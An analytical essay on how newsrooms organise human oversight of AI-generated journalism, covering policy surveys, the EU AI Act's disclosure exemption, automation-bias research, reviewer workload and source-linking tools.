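Most news organisations that have published policies agree that humans should supervise AI. Becker, Simon and Crum (2023), in *Policies in Parallel?*, analysed 52 policies from 12 countries, including 11 from Germany. They had contacted 207 organisations, but 127 did not respond and ten had policies they would not share. The sample therefore overrepresents organisations willing to share their policies.

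Of the 52 policies, 44 required some human supervision. Thirty-four required it at all times for text and other AI output, five required it sometimes, and 13 did not specify. Only four mentioned any way of enforcing the rules or checking that staff followed them, and Becker and colleagues call the great majority "essentially toothless". Forty-seven policies mentioned telling readers about AI use, but 39 of those did not specify how.

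Thirty-six of the policies covered only journalists or the newsroom, while 15 covered every department. The difference matters when another department produces text that readers take for news. Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, for example, argued that newsroom standards did not apply to a report-writing tool built outside the newsroom.

Becker and colleagues also measured how much wording the policies shared. They counted the five-word sequences in each policy and calculated the cosine distance between every pair:

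distance = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A and B are the lists of counts for the two policies. The distance is 0 if the policies contain the same sequences in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. Most pairs of AI policies were more than 0.6 apart, whereas pairs from a sample of ten general editorial guidelines were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 apart. The AI policies therefore resembled one another more in content than in wording, though 31 of them were machine translations into English, which could affect the result.

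The researchers think that organisations copied one another because they were uncertain about a new technology, but their method cannot prove it. An interview in CJR supports the idea. Tess Jeffers, who leads newsroom AI at the *Wall Street Journal*, said that the newspaper's first draft of its AI policy, in 2023, drew on *Wired*'s policy and on an early survey of other organisations' rules. If many policies draw on the same sources, their agreement on human supervision is not independent evidence that supervision works.

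De-Lima-Santos and colleagues reached similar conclusions from 37 guidelines in 17 countries. They found that keeping a human in the loop was central, but that few guidelines gave even basic examples of how to apply their principles. They warned that guidelines could be "aspirational rather than operational", particularly when newsrooms depend on other companies' models. The two studies' samples overlap considerably, with at least 19 organisations in both. The 37 guidelines also include those of the software company Adobe and the British regulator Ofcom, so not all are newsroom policies.

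Most of these documents date from 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and many organisations have probably revised theirs. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), for which a working group at the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) reviewed 30 research articles, acknowledges this time lag. It still concludes that few policies turn human supervision into concrete steps, and that some permit "appropriate" uses without defining them. Older photo-editing rules had the same weakness, because journalists and editors could disagree about what counted as "excessive" retouching.

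Claudia Báez, a member of the group, said that when Latin American newsrooms have a policy but don't apply it, journalists use personal AI accounts without oversight, and the human in the loop exists only in theory. She gave the example of the Colombian newspaper *El Espectador*, where AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months. This is one practitioner's account, but it is consistent with the signs of hidden AI use in the British survey.

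Even a careful newsroom policy can become outdated when an AI developer changes its terms of service. CNTI cites a study of the terms for 16 AI tools, which found that most let the developer change them without notice. An editor who approved a tool in January may by June be relying on terms that no longer apply.

### How many journalists have oversight rules

Thurman and Thäsler-Kordonouri surveyed UK journalists for the Reuters Institute in late 2024, and 44 percent said that their main news outlet had guidelines on human oversight of AI. This is a share of journalists, not of newsrooms, and a large organisation can employ many of them. The survey's figures for outlets also exclude people who answered "don't know". This is reasonable for estimating what outlets have done, but journalists who don't know whether a rule exists are unlikely to be following it.

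Rules seem to have been rarer elsewhere. The Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed 221 journalists in the Global South in late 2024, and about 80 percent said their newsroom had no AI policy, according to CNTI. Both figures are two years old, and 221 journalists is a small sample for such a large part of the world.

Rules may influence what journalists do. CNTI describes a study of Twitter posts which found that journalists generally followed their employers' social media policies, even when these restricted what they could say. A rule that reporters must open their sources may be harder to enforce, because an editor can see a tweet but a failure to open a source usually leaves no trace.

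### The case for short rules

Some editors prefer general principles to detailed instructions. Tav Klitgaard, chief executive of the Danish news company Zetland, told CJR that recommendations of particular models and lists of dos and don'ts soon become outdated. The principle of responsibility for every published word applies to any tool, while a rule about ChatGPT-3.5 would be of little use to a reporter working with an agent that searches files and writes a draft by itself.

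A short rule also leaves less room for excuses. If a policy lists ten forbidden uses, a reporter can argue that an eleventh was allowed. Predicting every case is hard. Alex Preston used AI on his own draft of a book review, and the tool added passages from another newspaper. A rule that writers answer for everything they submit covers this case without mentioning editing tools.

Klitgaard went further and said Zetland's policy was "not at all important" because its journalistic culture was already strong. He doubted anyone ever looked at it. Culture may be enough at a small company whose staff talk to one another regularly, but a freelancer who has never visited the office cannot absorb it. Crikey's contributor had not received the written rules either. Zetland has also had to revise its principles and expects to do so again, so general wording does not entirely remove the need for updates.

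Researchers' criticism concerns what happens before publication. A rule that makes an editor responsible for a false quotation does not require the reporter to search for the exact words in the source. Instructions for such checks need not become outdated when the software changes, because a reporter can compare a quotation with a recording whichever model was used. A policy could therefore name a few checks that every AI-assisted article needs without listing specific tools.

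### Press council codes

Press councils are non-governmental bodies through which newspapers and broadcasters regulate themselves. They generally rely on publicity more than fines. Becker and colleagues cite a study of 55 council codes from 45 countries, which found that the codes stress fairness, accuracy and independence but are often very general. Some councils have written guidance on AI. Finland's Council for Mass Media published its guidelines in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, and the Belgian Raad voor de Journalistiek followed in March 2023.

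Norway's press council needed only the ordinary duty to check information, whatever the source, to rule against Nettavisen over its invented quotation. The ruling supports the argument for general rules, at least when the error is clear and the victim complains. A council that waits for complaints is less likely to hear about a misleading summary that names nobody.

### The EU's disclosure rule

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

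In guidelines on the rule, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly enough to cover most news, including politics, public services, courts, health and science. In one of its examples, a newspaper's website carries an AI-generated summary of a journalist's article about a town council decision, and the newspaper has to label the summary unless someone reviews it.

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, postponed other parts of the Act, such as the duties for high-risk AI systems. Within Article 50, it gave extra time only to developers of existing systems, who had until 2 December to make those systems' output identifiable as AI-generated, as Article 50(2) requires. Publishers do not have to label AI texts they published before 2 August, but they do have to label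 a text generated before that date if they publish it afterwards without review.

The Commission's guidelines set a fairly demanding standard for human review. Someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text, and the review must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control requires an editor who can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting spelling, having an editorial policy, running an automated check or giving cursory approval is not enough. The guidelines are more specific than most newsroom policies that researchers have analysed.

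The exemption also lapses if AI makes substantive changes after an editor has signed off the text. If an editor approves a 900-word article and a colleague then asks a chatbot to cut it to 500 words, someone must review the shorter version or the publisher must label it. Steven Rosenbaum's book illustrates why this condition exists, since by his account AI altered some of the quotations during editing.

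National authorities enforce the rule, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so a local publisher with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €60,000.

### What the exemption encourages

The law does not require anyone to check AI-written text, so a publisher can label it and publish it unread. If a newspaper produced 100 AI summaries a day and an editor needed five minutes to check each one, the checks would take more than eight hours a day. Software could add the labels at almost no cost. But a publisher that fears labels would reduce readers' trust has a useful incentive to pay an editor to check the text instead.

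The same publisher also has a reason to treat a quick glance as a review. The Commission rules this out, but a regulator cannot tell from an unlabelled article how long an editor spent reviewing it, and an AI detector would not show this either. A publisher could make its claim of human review more credible by recording who reviewed each text and which sources they opened.

Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains that media companies that sign this voluntary code may use their existing editorial procedures to claim the exemption, so they do not need a second system of review. But existing procedures vary. Under the newspaper model that Borel and colleagues described, an editor questions doubtful claims without checking every fact. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept that as the fact-checking the Commission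 requires.

Readers may also be told less about AI use than newsroom policies promise. Most of the policies Becker and colleagues studied commit to some disclosure, though few specify when. Under Article 50(4), however, a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor reviews it properly. If a genuine review misses an invented quotation, the publisher has not broken this rule, because the rule requires the text to be reviewed but does not require it to be accurate.

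Article 50(4) does not cover chatbots that answer individual readers, because the European Commission does not treat a news summary as published if only the person who requested it can see it. According to the Commission's website, Article 50(1) separately requires developers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule therefore entitles *Aftonbladet*'s readers to know that a chatbot is answering them, but it does not require an editor to review the answers.

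The exemption also does not address how reporters use AI for research, because notes and summaries that stay inside a newsroom are not published. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, based on interviews with 16 media professionals, argues that human approval of a finished article is therefore weak evidence of editorial control. If a reporter's AI tool finds five documents supporting library closures but misses the residents' objections, an editor may confirm every sentence in the resulting article without learning that the objections exist.

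The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, addresses this problem more directly. According to the same study, it calls for editorial oversight of both AI output and the processes that produce it. For the library story, that would mean asking which documents the tool searched and what the reporter told it to look for.

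## Ways of organising human checks and their limits

Article 50(4) and most newsroom policies rely on a person to check what a model wrote. The argument for this is that models make errors that look right, people who use the models accept some of them, and published errors harm people. Since only a person can answer for that harm, a person must check the output before publication.

### Testing the argument

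How often models make such errors depends on the task. In the 2025 tests, the errors were common in answers about the TikTok documents and rare in most short summaries of council meetings. Checking every sentence is therefore more justified for research in a large set of documents than for a 200-word summary of one meeting.

There is good evidence that people accept wrong AI output, though little of it comes from journalists. Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries for the Reuters Institute article *From guidelines to architecture*. The article also describes three studies by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, with 1,372 participants. Participants adopted AI output even when it had been made wrong on purpose, and their confidence rose regardless. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

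The harm from errors also varies, from a clumsy headline to an invented quotation that damages a councillor's reputation, so some output needs much more thorough checking than the rest.

Responsibility for an article can be legal or moral. A publisher can correct an article that none of its staff read, apologise for it and pay compensation, so legal responsibility does not depend on a check. Moral responsibility usually requires that a person helped to cause the outcome and understood the situation well enough, according to *Don't blame me* (2026). In its experiment, people who oversaw a system but had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the resulting drone crash. An editor who has to approve 200 summaries in an hour may be in a similar position.

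A human check prevents errors only if the checker would catch them. There is reason to doubt this, because the checker is also a person reading fluent text. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) found the assumption that people will catch errors behind 41 policy documents, and concluded that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require. An oversight rule that does not work can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets agencies and suppliers blame the staff who operate it.

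Green's examples include software that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A judge has no document to check the software's prediction against, whereas a reporter can check a quotation against a recording. Checks on news articles are therefore more likely to work, if someone makes the comparison.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet, which apply readily to a newsroom. The editor must be able to change or stop the story (causal power) and understand the situation well enough to judge it (epistemic access), which means seeing the sources and knowing which parts AI wrote. The editor also needs enough attention and freedom to act deliberately (self-control), and must want to find errors (fitting intentions). A policy that only names an approving editor secures no more than the power to stop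 the story. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that employers can influence intentions by making the work satisfying, but reviewing hundreds of nearly identical summaries is tedious.

### Approval by a second editor

If two people each catch 70 percent of errors and work independently, together they catch 91 percent (1 − 0.3²). Cymek (2024) gives this calculation in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, but warns that people who check one after the other are rarely independent.

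A second checker adds less than expected partly because some errors are hard for everybody to find. Suppose that half the errors in a newspaper are obvious, so that every checker finds them, and half are so plausible that each checker finds only 40 percent. One checker catches 70 percent of all errors. Two catch 82 percent, rather than the 91 percent they would catch if all errors were equally hard to find. The errors that remain are all plausible ones, which chat models are good at producing.

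Another reason is that people may make less effort when they know somebody else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. In Cymek's second experiment, 57 people searched images for a hidden letter, a task designed to resemble reading mammograms. Some worked alone, some went first in a pair, and some went second and saw the marks that a reliable colleague had supposedly made. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors spent 8.9.

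In the final part, the colleague's marks stopped appearing, leaving nine letters for the second inspectors to find by themselves. They found 3.1 on average, about the same as people who worked alone (3.2). Although the second inspectors worked faster than the first, adding their finds to those of the first inspectors nearly doubled the number of letters found, to 6.1.

Studies of other tasks are less encouraging. In a proofreading experiment that Cymek reviews, people who took over a document from a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but this did not happen when the colleague was less reliable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person flight crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automated system had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions.

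A checker who tends to defer can therefore add protection, but how much depends on how the work is set up. An editor who reads a polished draft, knowing the reporter has already checked it, is in much the same position as the proofreaders. Opening the sources before seeing anyone else's verdict makes the editor more independent. As with cognitive forcing, the aim is to make the editor form a judgement first. Distance from the draft also seems to help, since the editor in the student newsroom caught lines that the students had been willing to say on camera.

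People also become worse at finding errors when errors are rare. Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that staff inspect. A newsroom could occasionally put an invented quotation into a draft, tell its editors that it does this, and have the software block publication until someone removes the quotation. Editors would then have a reason to keep looking, and the newsroom would learn how often they find the planted quotations.

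### The time that full checking takes

It is easy to underestimate how long checking takes. Suppose a newsroom publishes 50 AI-assisted stories a day, each with 20 factual claims, and 1 percent of the claims are wrong. That is 1,000 claims a day, 10 of them wrong. At two minutes per claim, checking them all would take about 33 hours, or more than four people working full time.

| Way of checking | Hours a day | Errors published |
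|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Every claim, by a reviewer who catches 60% | 33 | 4 |
| Every claim, by a reviewer who catches 80% | 33 | 2 |
| Every claim, by two independent reviewers who each catch 60% | 67 | 1.6 |
| The five riskiest claims in each story, by a reviewer who catches 80% | 8 | 4.4 |

The last row assumes that the five riskiest claims in each story contain seven of the day's ten errors. If editors can predict where errors are that well, checking only those claims catches almost as many errors as carelessly checking every claim, in a quarter of the time. Raising a reviewer's detection rate from 60 to 80 percent costs far less than hiring a second reviewer and works nearly as well. The second reviewer would add even less if both tended to miss the same errors.

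The German magazine *Der Spiegel* has one of the largest fact-checking departments in the world, but it still cannot check every article. Digiday reports that a 2008 University of Hamburg paper counted 1,153 corrections by the department in a single issue, before chat models existed. When the checkers have only about 30 minutes before an online article appears, they prioritise dates, names, quotations and the trustworthiness of sources. At two minutes a claim, they would get through 15 of the 20 claims in the example. These priorities help them catch invented quotations, but they could miss an opinion that a model has restated as fact.

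The time also depends on who does the checking. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a newsroom that uses AI in more than 200 stories a day and has a person check every one. Trattner's explanation is that the check is quick for whoever did the work. A reporter who sat through the council meeting can correct a model's 300-word version in a few minutes. If the model also did the research, nobody in the newsroom has done that work, and the check becomes slow again.

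### Links from claims to sources

Software can speed up each check by linking every claim to the passage it came from. If this cut the average from two minutes to 30 seconds, full checking in the example would take about eight hours instead of 33.

Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) built such a tool for investigative reporters and describe it in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*. It runs on an ordinary computer, so confidential documents never leave the building. A small language model first describes the collection, then plans five to seven lines of inquiry. For each one, it searches the documents and writes a report in which every claim has a code that leads to the exact source passage. The tool then scores the reports for relevance and coverage and merges those that pass into one summary.

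The researchers tested three models on 64 documents about AI's effect on the environment and 292 about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen. They split the reports into individual claims and checked each one. Their hallucination index gives 1 point for a minor hallucination, 2 for a major one and 3 for a critical one, and averages the total per report.

| Model | Documents | Claims supported by a cited passage | Hallucination index | Citations that led nowhere |
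|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | AI and environment | 95% | 1.83 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | AI and environment | 100% | 8.57 | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AI and environment | 92% | 22.50 | 0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | Golf course | 98% | 1.00 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Golf course | 100% | 1.50 | 0% |

Gemma needed too much memory to process the golf course documents. On the environmental documents, all of GPT-OSS's citations led to real passages, but its index of 22.5 means between 7 and 23 hallucinations in an average report. It often mentioned documents and facts that its search had not found. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on its training data, which probably covered AI and the environment far better than a Scottish planning dispute. The model was less reliable on the better-known subject, the opposite of what a reporter might expect.

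Merging the reports created further risks. The tool could not correct errors, so a hallucination in one report passed unchanged into the summary. Qwen, the most reliable model, also added two severe hallucinations and one invalid citation when it merged the golf course reports. Someone who had checked only the individual reports would have missed these, so the check has to cover the final text.

The researchers ran only a few tests, and small models can give different results each time they run. Current models may be much better. The design is still useful because it lets a reporter see where an error entered. Qwen and GPT-OSS also reliably recorded when a search had found nothing, which a reporter would want to know before writing that no evidence exists.

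In *How can AI agents support journalists' work?*, Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025) interviewed 12 journalists, most of whom covered the war in Ukraine. All of them insisted on links to the original posts. The researchers then built TeleFlash, which searched more than 170 channels on the messaging service Telegram each morning and wrote a summary with a link for every point. One summary still treated a person who appeared in two posts as two different people. A journalist who opened only one of the links would not have found the mistake, because the model made it when combining the posts.

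Links also don't help if nobody opens them, and most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never did. Veronika Macurova Krizova, responsible for AI governance at Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute, "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets".

### AI for form, people for meaning

Some newsrooms reduce checking by restricting what AI may change. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* draws on 2026 interviews with media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. They were mostly willing to let AI change a story's form (its language, length, format or tone), but they wanted people to keep control of its meaning (including its facts, interpretation and position).

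The division is sensible, but the two are hard to separate. A producer at a German public broadcaster pointed out that "they opened their shops again" is neutral, whereas "they could open their shops again" suggests that something had prevented them from opening. An editor might regard replacing one with the other as a change of style.

The researchers tested the division on 12 news articles from Germany, Australia and China. Four models rewrote each article for five audiences, such as young people on social media, radio listeners over 65 and subject specialists. Each model did this once with a simple request and once with an instruction to change only the form, which produced 480 versions. For every article, a researcher had listed two to four pieces of information that readers needed to understand it.

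None of the omissions changed the article's main idea, but on average the versions kept only about 75 percent of the essential information. The instruction to preserve meaning improved this by only about 5 percentage points. The English and German versions had to fit into 120 to 180 words, so some loss was likely, and a human editor would also have cut facts to meet that limit.

Versions for different audiences also left out different facts. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all items across two lists that appear in only one of them. If one version keeps the cost and date of a library closure, and another also keeps the residents' objections, the distance is one third. For one model, the average distance between versions for language learners and versions for specialists was 0.32.

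An editor who approves the original article has not approved the versions made from it. Checking every version in full may be impossible, but an editor could list the essential facts once and have software search each version for them. A person would then need to read only the versions that seemed to be missing a fact.

### Training

Training is cheaper than a second editor, but its effect depends on what it teaches. The Swiss journalists who learned to write better prompts did not make fewer factual errors overall. Skitka and colleagues trained people about automation bias itself, which made them less likely to follow wrong advice but no less likely to miss a problem that the system had not flagged.

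This result is plausible for newsrooms too. A reporter who knows that chatbots invent quotations can be suspicious of every quotation in a draft, but a reporter who knows that they leave things out still doesn't know what is missing from a summary. Training is therefore likely to help most when it teaches a specific action, such as searching a recording for the exact words. To find omissions, reporters need something to compare the summary with, such as the meeting's agenda.

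### Named roles and committees

The Reuters Institute describes three ways newsrooms govern AI. In some, journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without a policy. Others have written principles and a committee with members from several departments, and have a person approve AI-generated content. A few larger organisations, including the BBC, Czech Television and the Finnish broadcaster YLE, have also appointed people whose job is responsible AI. In a survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, 57 percent had no AI representation.

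At the BBC, James Fletcher leads a team that works on risk, policy and the evaluation of AI systems, while a separate unit remains in charge of editorial principles. Fletcher's team does not approve individual stories. He says the BBC already trusts thousands of staff to make editorial decisions and ask a central team for support when they need it, and he wants AI governance to work the same way.

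A central team can also find errors that no single editor could see. Fletcher gives the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often. An editor can't detect this from one article, because its subject may be a man, but the pattern shows up across 10,000 articles. Checking many summaries together could similarly reveal that a summary tool regularly drops the name of the person who made a claim.

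Named roles can fail if they only pass work down to others, for example if a head of AI sends round a checklist without giving staff time to complete it. Annika Ruoranen, formerly the responsible AI lead at YLE, described having to ask middle managers who were already "super packed" to take on AI governance.

Committees would be more useful if they asked for evidence before approving a tool. Green proposes that government agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then get public approval. A newsroom could adopt all of this except the public approval. Before it launched AI summaries, its committee could ask how many planted errors editors caught in a trial and how long the checking took. The editors and managers who spoke to the Reuters Institute describe structures and concerns but do not report whether a new role or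 committee reduced errors.

### Rules in the publishing software

The Reuters Institute's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* argues that newsrooms often equate responsible AI with human oversight and so overlook other arrangements. Some of these build rules into the software, so that following them doesn't depend on a busy editor's memory.

Scroll, an Indian news site, limits how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review, a rule it introduced because reviewers were tired. Sannuta Raghu, its head of AI product, said staff go over AI text "with this fine-tooth comb", even text they would otherwise be comfortable publishing. A limit protects the attention reviewers need to check text properly, and it means managers have to accept that more AI text requires more reviewers.

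Raghu has also developed the "News Atom", which labels the sentences of a story with where the information came from, who said it and the editorial context. In the library example, the label on the sentence predicting that older residents would lose internet access would include the union's name. If a chat model later shortened the article and dropped the name, software could compare the new sentence with the label and warn an editor. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, is exploring whether the system could become one.

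Software could go further and block any quotation that the reporter hadn't linked to a recording or document. That would probably have stopped the invented quotations at Nettavisen and the *New York Times*, or at least forced someone to look for the source. But the software can only confirm that a link exists. A reporter in a hurry could attach the right recording without listening to it, just as an editor can tick the review box without reviewing the story.

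Chatbots for readers need a different rule because nobody can approve each answer. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, limits its chatbot, Chat Migrante, to selected official sources and its own journalism. The company that built the chatbot runs regular automated tests, and Factchequeado does its own evaluation every two weeks. A wrong answer can still reach readers between checks, but a fault should not last for months.

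### Automated checks before human ones

*Der Spiegel* has tried using AI to select statements for its fact-checkers to investigate. According to the Online News Association's *Case Study*, its prototype extracts factual statements from an article and compares them with the model's built-in knowledge and with web searches. It then gives each statement a confidence score and flags those with low scores for the fact-checkers. The case study describes what *Der Spiegel* hoped to gain but gives no error rates.

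Such a tool could save a lot of time. Suppose it flagged 100 of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example, including eight of the ten errors. A reviewer who caught 80 percent of those eight errors would find about six in a little over three hours, compared with eight in 33 hours for a full check. However, nobody would check the other 900 claims, which would contain the remaining two errors.

People may pay less attention to material that a machine has already checked, even when they look at all of it. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected. The robot missed five of the 96 defects and correctly marked the rest. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students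 working after the robot. Both groups examined almost the whole surface of the boards, so the second group apparently paid less attention to what they saw.

The robot was still worth having. Together with the students, it missed fewer than two of the 96 defects. If students working alone had found all the defects at the same rate as those five, they would have missed about 15. The case for an automated check depends on people missing fewer errors with it than without it, so the machine has to be good. A tool that missed half the errors in an article and made the fact-checkers less attentive could leave the newsroom worse off.

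Fact-checkers can estimate how many errors the tool misses by also checking a random sample of the claims it did not flag. In the example, checking 30 of these claims a day would take an hour. The sample would contain only one or two errors a month, so checking it would correct few errors in the day's articles, but over a year it would show whether the tool was missing more than the newsroom had assumed.

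### Sources that the tool never found

A reviewer cannot tell from a tool's output what the tool failed to return. The 2026 interview team, for example, asked three AI systems about a permit that allows a German meat plant to extract groundwater. The investigative newsroom CORRECTIV had published the answer on an open web page, but GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that they could not find the figures, and Gemini 3 gave wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the page's address, all three correctly answered that the permit runs until 2042 and allows 1.3 million cubic metres a year.

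This was one of only four such cases, and it does not show that AI misses more than an ordinary search would. But a search engine at least lists pages the reporter can open, while a chatbot's answer does not show which pages it left out. A Chinese journalist told the researchers that on a subject she had covered before, the AI's response "consisted entirely of my own previous coverage".

The objection is correct about the final approval, but a newsroom can also check earlier in the process. An editor could ask what the reporter searched for, in which languages, and whom they called. For an important story, a colleague could look for sources without AI and compare the results. Reporters also miss sources when they work without AI. A manager at a German public broadcaster said that journalists fall into routines and keep going back to familiar experts, and saw AI as a way to find others.

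### Responsibility without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents involving complex automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone takes the blame and so protects the technological system.

Journalists can end up in this position. One journalist interviewed for the 2026 study worked at a state-affiliated news organisation in China, where a manager had told staff who were short of ideas to "ask AI and give me a dozen questions". The journalist said, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far." A journalist at a German public broadcaster described a colleague who had lost her position over an AI-generated image in a news report. She pitied the colleague, who had been busy and stressed,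 but thought the outcome was right because "we own our stories".

Sorrentino and colleagues add that organisations can point to a human in the loop while the workflow gives that person little real control. They also warn that a chatbot's explanations can weaken oversight further. A journalist who reads that a framing "serves the public interest" may feel that they have examined the choice when they have only read a justification for it.

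Journalists should still answer for their work. A reporter who secretly uses a chatbot against the rules, as *Berlingske* said its journalist had done, has control and misuses it. The objection applies when managers choose the tool, set the quota and leave no time for checking, in which case they should share the responsibility. A newsroom could apply this by asking after every serious error how many stories the reporter and the editor had handled that day, and who had set that number.

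### Lost time and fading skills

Checking a chatbot's work can take more time than the chatbot saves, as it did for the experienced quiz maker at NRK. Suppose a reporter needs 60 minutes to write a story and 15 to check it, because the facts are fresh in their mind. With a chat model, the draft takes 10 minutes, so the reporter saves time only if checking takes less than 65. If the story contains 20 claims, that allows about three and a quarter minutes for each. This is easy when the model drafts from the reporter's own notes and much harder when the model has done the research.

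The AI "rewrite desk" at Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* suggests that such tools can save reporters time. Leila Atassi, the editor who runs it day to day, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have gained an extra day to report in the field. Atassi is responsible for the project, however, and her account does not include an error count. If reporters do spend the day in the field, they also learn more about their subjects, which should help them spot a model's mistakes.

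The opposite could happen in newsrooms that use AI for the reporting itself. Journalists interviewed by Dodds and colleagues worried that AI would erode verification and fact-checking. Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of Media Trust Group in Nigeria, told the Reuters Institute that many young people in his newsroom "are not thinking a lot". Editors have long made similar complaints about young journalists, and nobody seems to have measured the same journalists' skills over several years of using chat models.

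Every arrangement for human checks depends on people who could have done the work themselves, so it is reasonable to worry that reporters will lose that ability if they rely on AI. A reporter learns what council budgets usually leave out by reading several in full. Newsrooms could preserve this knowledge by having each reporter do some research without AI and then compare the result with a chat model's version. This would take time, but the newsroom would also learn what its tools tend to miss.
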